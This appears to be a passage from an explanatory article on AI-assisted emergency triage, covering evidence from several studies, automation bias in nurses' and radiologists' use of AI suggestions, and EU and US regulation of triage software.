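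- Two physicians looked for triage errors in 300 charts per system, yet the table of results gives 57, 130 and 162 errors among 6,000 patients each.
- Every satisfaction score was between 8 and 10 for Infermedica, between 7 and 9 for the ESI, and between 6 and 8 for the Manchester scale. Thousands of real patients seldom agree so neatly.

The study also left out patients who were unstable or needed immediate treatment, so even if its results were sound, it could not show whether Infermedica recognises the worst emergencies.

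There is even less evidence on LLMs in working departments. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (2025), Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues had ChatGPT assign levels on the Canadian scale to 138 patients in Riyadh after physicians had done so. They excluded patients who needed resuscitation. The comparison was prospective, because it used patients as they arrived, but it measured agreement with physicians, not the effect of ChatGPT's advice on care.

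*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, comes closer to ordinary use. Staff at one large emergency department used SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several LLMs, for four weeks. The researchers report that it fitted safely into the department's work, but that clinicians used it less and less over that period. This was an early-stage pilot, which can reveal obvious dangers and practical problems but not whether patients do better. It also evaluated clinical decision support in general, not suggested triage levels.

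Hospitals are adopting AI triage without waiting for trials. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses at nine emergency departments in Shanghai that had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. The system reads vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the patient's complaint and recommends one of four levels. The survey measured nurses' willingness to use the system but not patient outcomes.

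### When the nurse sees the suggestion first

In all these systems, a nurse is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, which works only if the nurse's judgement is partly independent of the suggestion. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model rates 20 of 100 critically ill patients as less urgent than they are. A nurse who assessed everyone without seeing the suggestions would identify 12 of those 20 and miss 8. If the same nurse usually accepted the suggestion and looked closely at only a quarter of the patients, the nurse would identify about 3 and miss 17.

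Seventeen percent is less than the share of critically ill patients, about a third, whom Californian nurses working without such a tool placed at level 3 or below. Relying on a good model can therefore be better than having none. But the patients it misses are likely to be those whose danger doesn't show in the data, and a nurse who looks at the screen before the patient may overlook that danger too.

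Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

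| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The results do not transfer directly to triage, where the nurse has the patient in front of them and a model might mislead less often than 12 times in 40. The model might also be more persuasive. The review raises the concern that an LLM's fluent, confident explanations could increase automation bias, though none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

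There is some evidence that nurses correct triage software. Physician's Weekly summarises a study of 229,744 patients for whom a computer calculated a level on the Canadian scale. Nurses changed 8.5% of the levels, mostly to more urgent ones. Patients whom the nurses placed at levels 4 and 5, the least urgent, had fewer admissions, intensive care consultations and deaths than patients whom the computer placed there, so the nurses had evidently moved out some patients who did not belong at those levels. The 91.5% of levels that nurses left unchanged are harder to interpret, because the record doesn't show whether a nurse checked the level or just clicked "accept".

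Adding nurses' predictions to a model's does not always improve accuracy. Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues in which nurses and a machine-learning model predicted at triage whether patients would be admitted. The model was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%, and combining the two did no better than the model alone. This result is not a reason to remove the nurse's check, because admission may depend largely on facts in the record, such as age and existing illness, while whether someone is about to collapse depends more on what a nurse can see.

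One way to protect that check is to have the nurse choose a level before the suggestion appears. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested the idea on members of the public, who judged the guilt of invented defendants with the help of a faulty AI system. Wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The study did not involve nurses, patients in danger or a queue. In a triage room, the extra step would take a few seconds per patient, and some nurses would probably learn to enter any level just to see the suggestion.

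Nurses' fear of blame also affects how freely they disagree with the software. TechTarget reports that when a health system introduced KATE, experienced nurses worried about its mistakes and their own liability. Managers worked with the Massachusetts Nurses Association to assure nurses that they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding KATE. This assurance makes it easier to overrule the software, but does not settle who is responsible when a nurse accepts a wrong suggestion.

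### Regulation

The EU's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses, in Annex III. Developers must manage risks, document how their systems work and make human oversight possible, including by enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The United States has no equivalent category for triage software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that the professional can review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in 2022 that excluded software for time-critical decisions from this exemption,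 and revised the guidance in January 2026. The exemption never covered software that advises patients directly, so an AI tool at the triage desk and a chatbot that answers the same question at home can fall under different rules.
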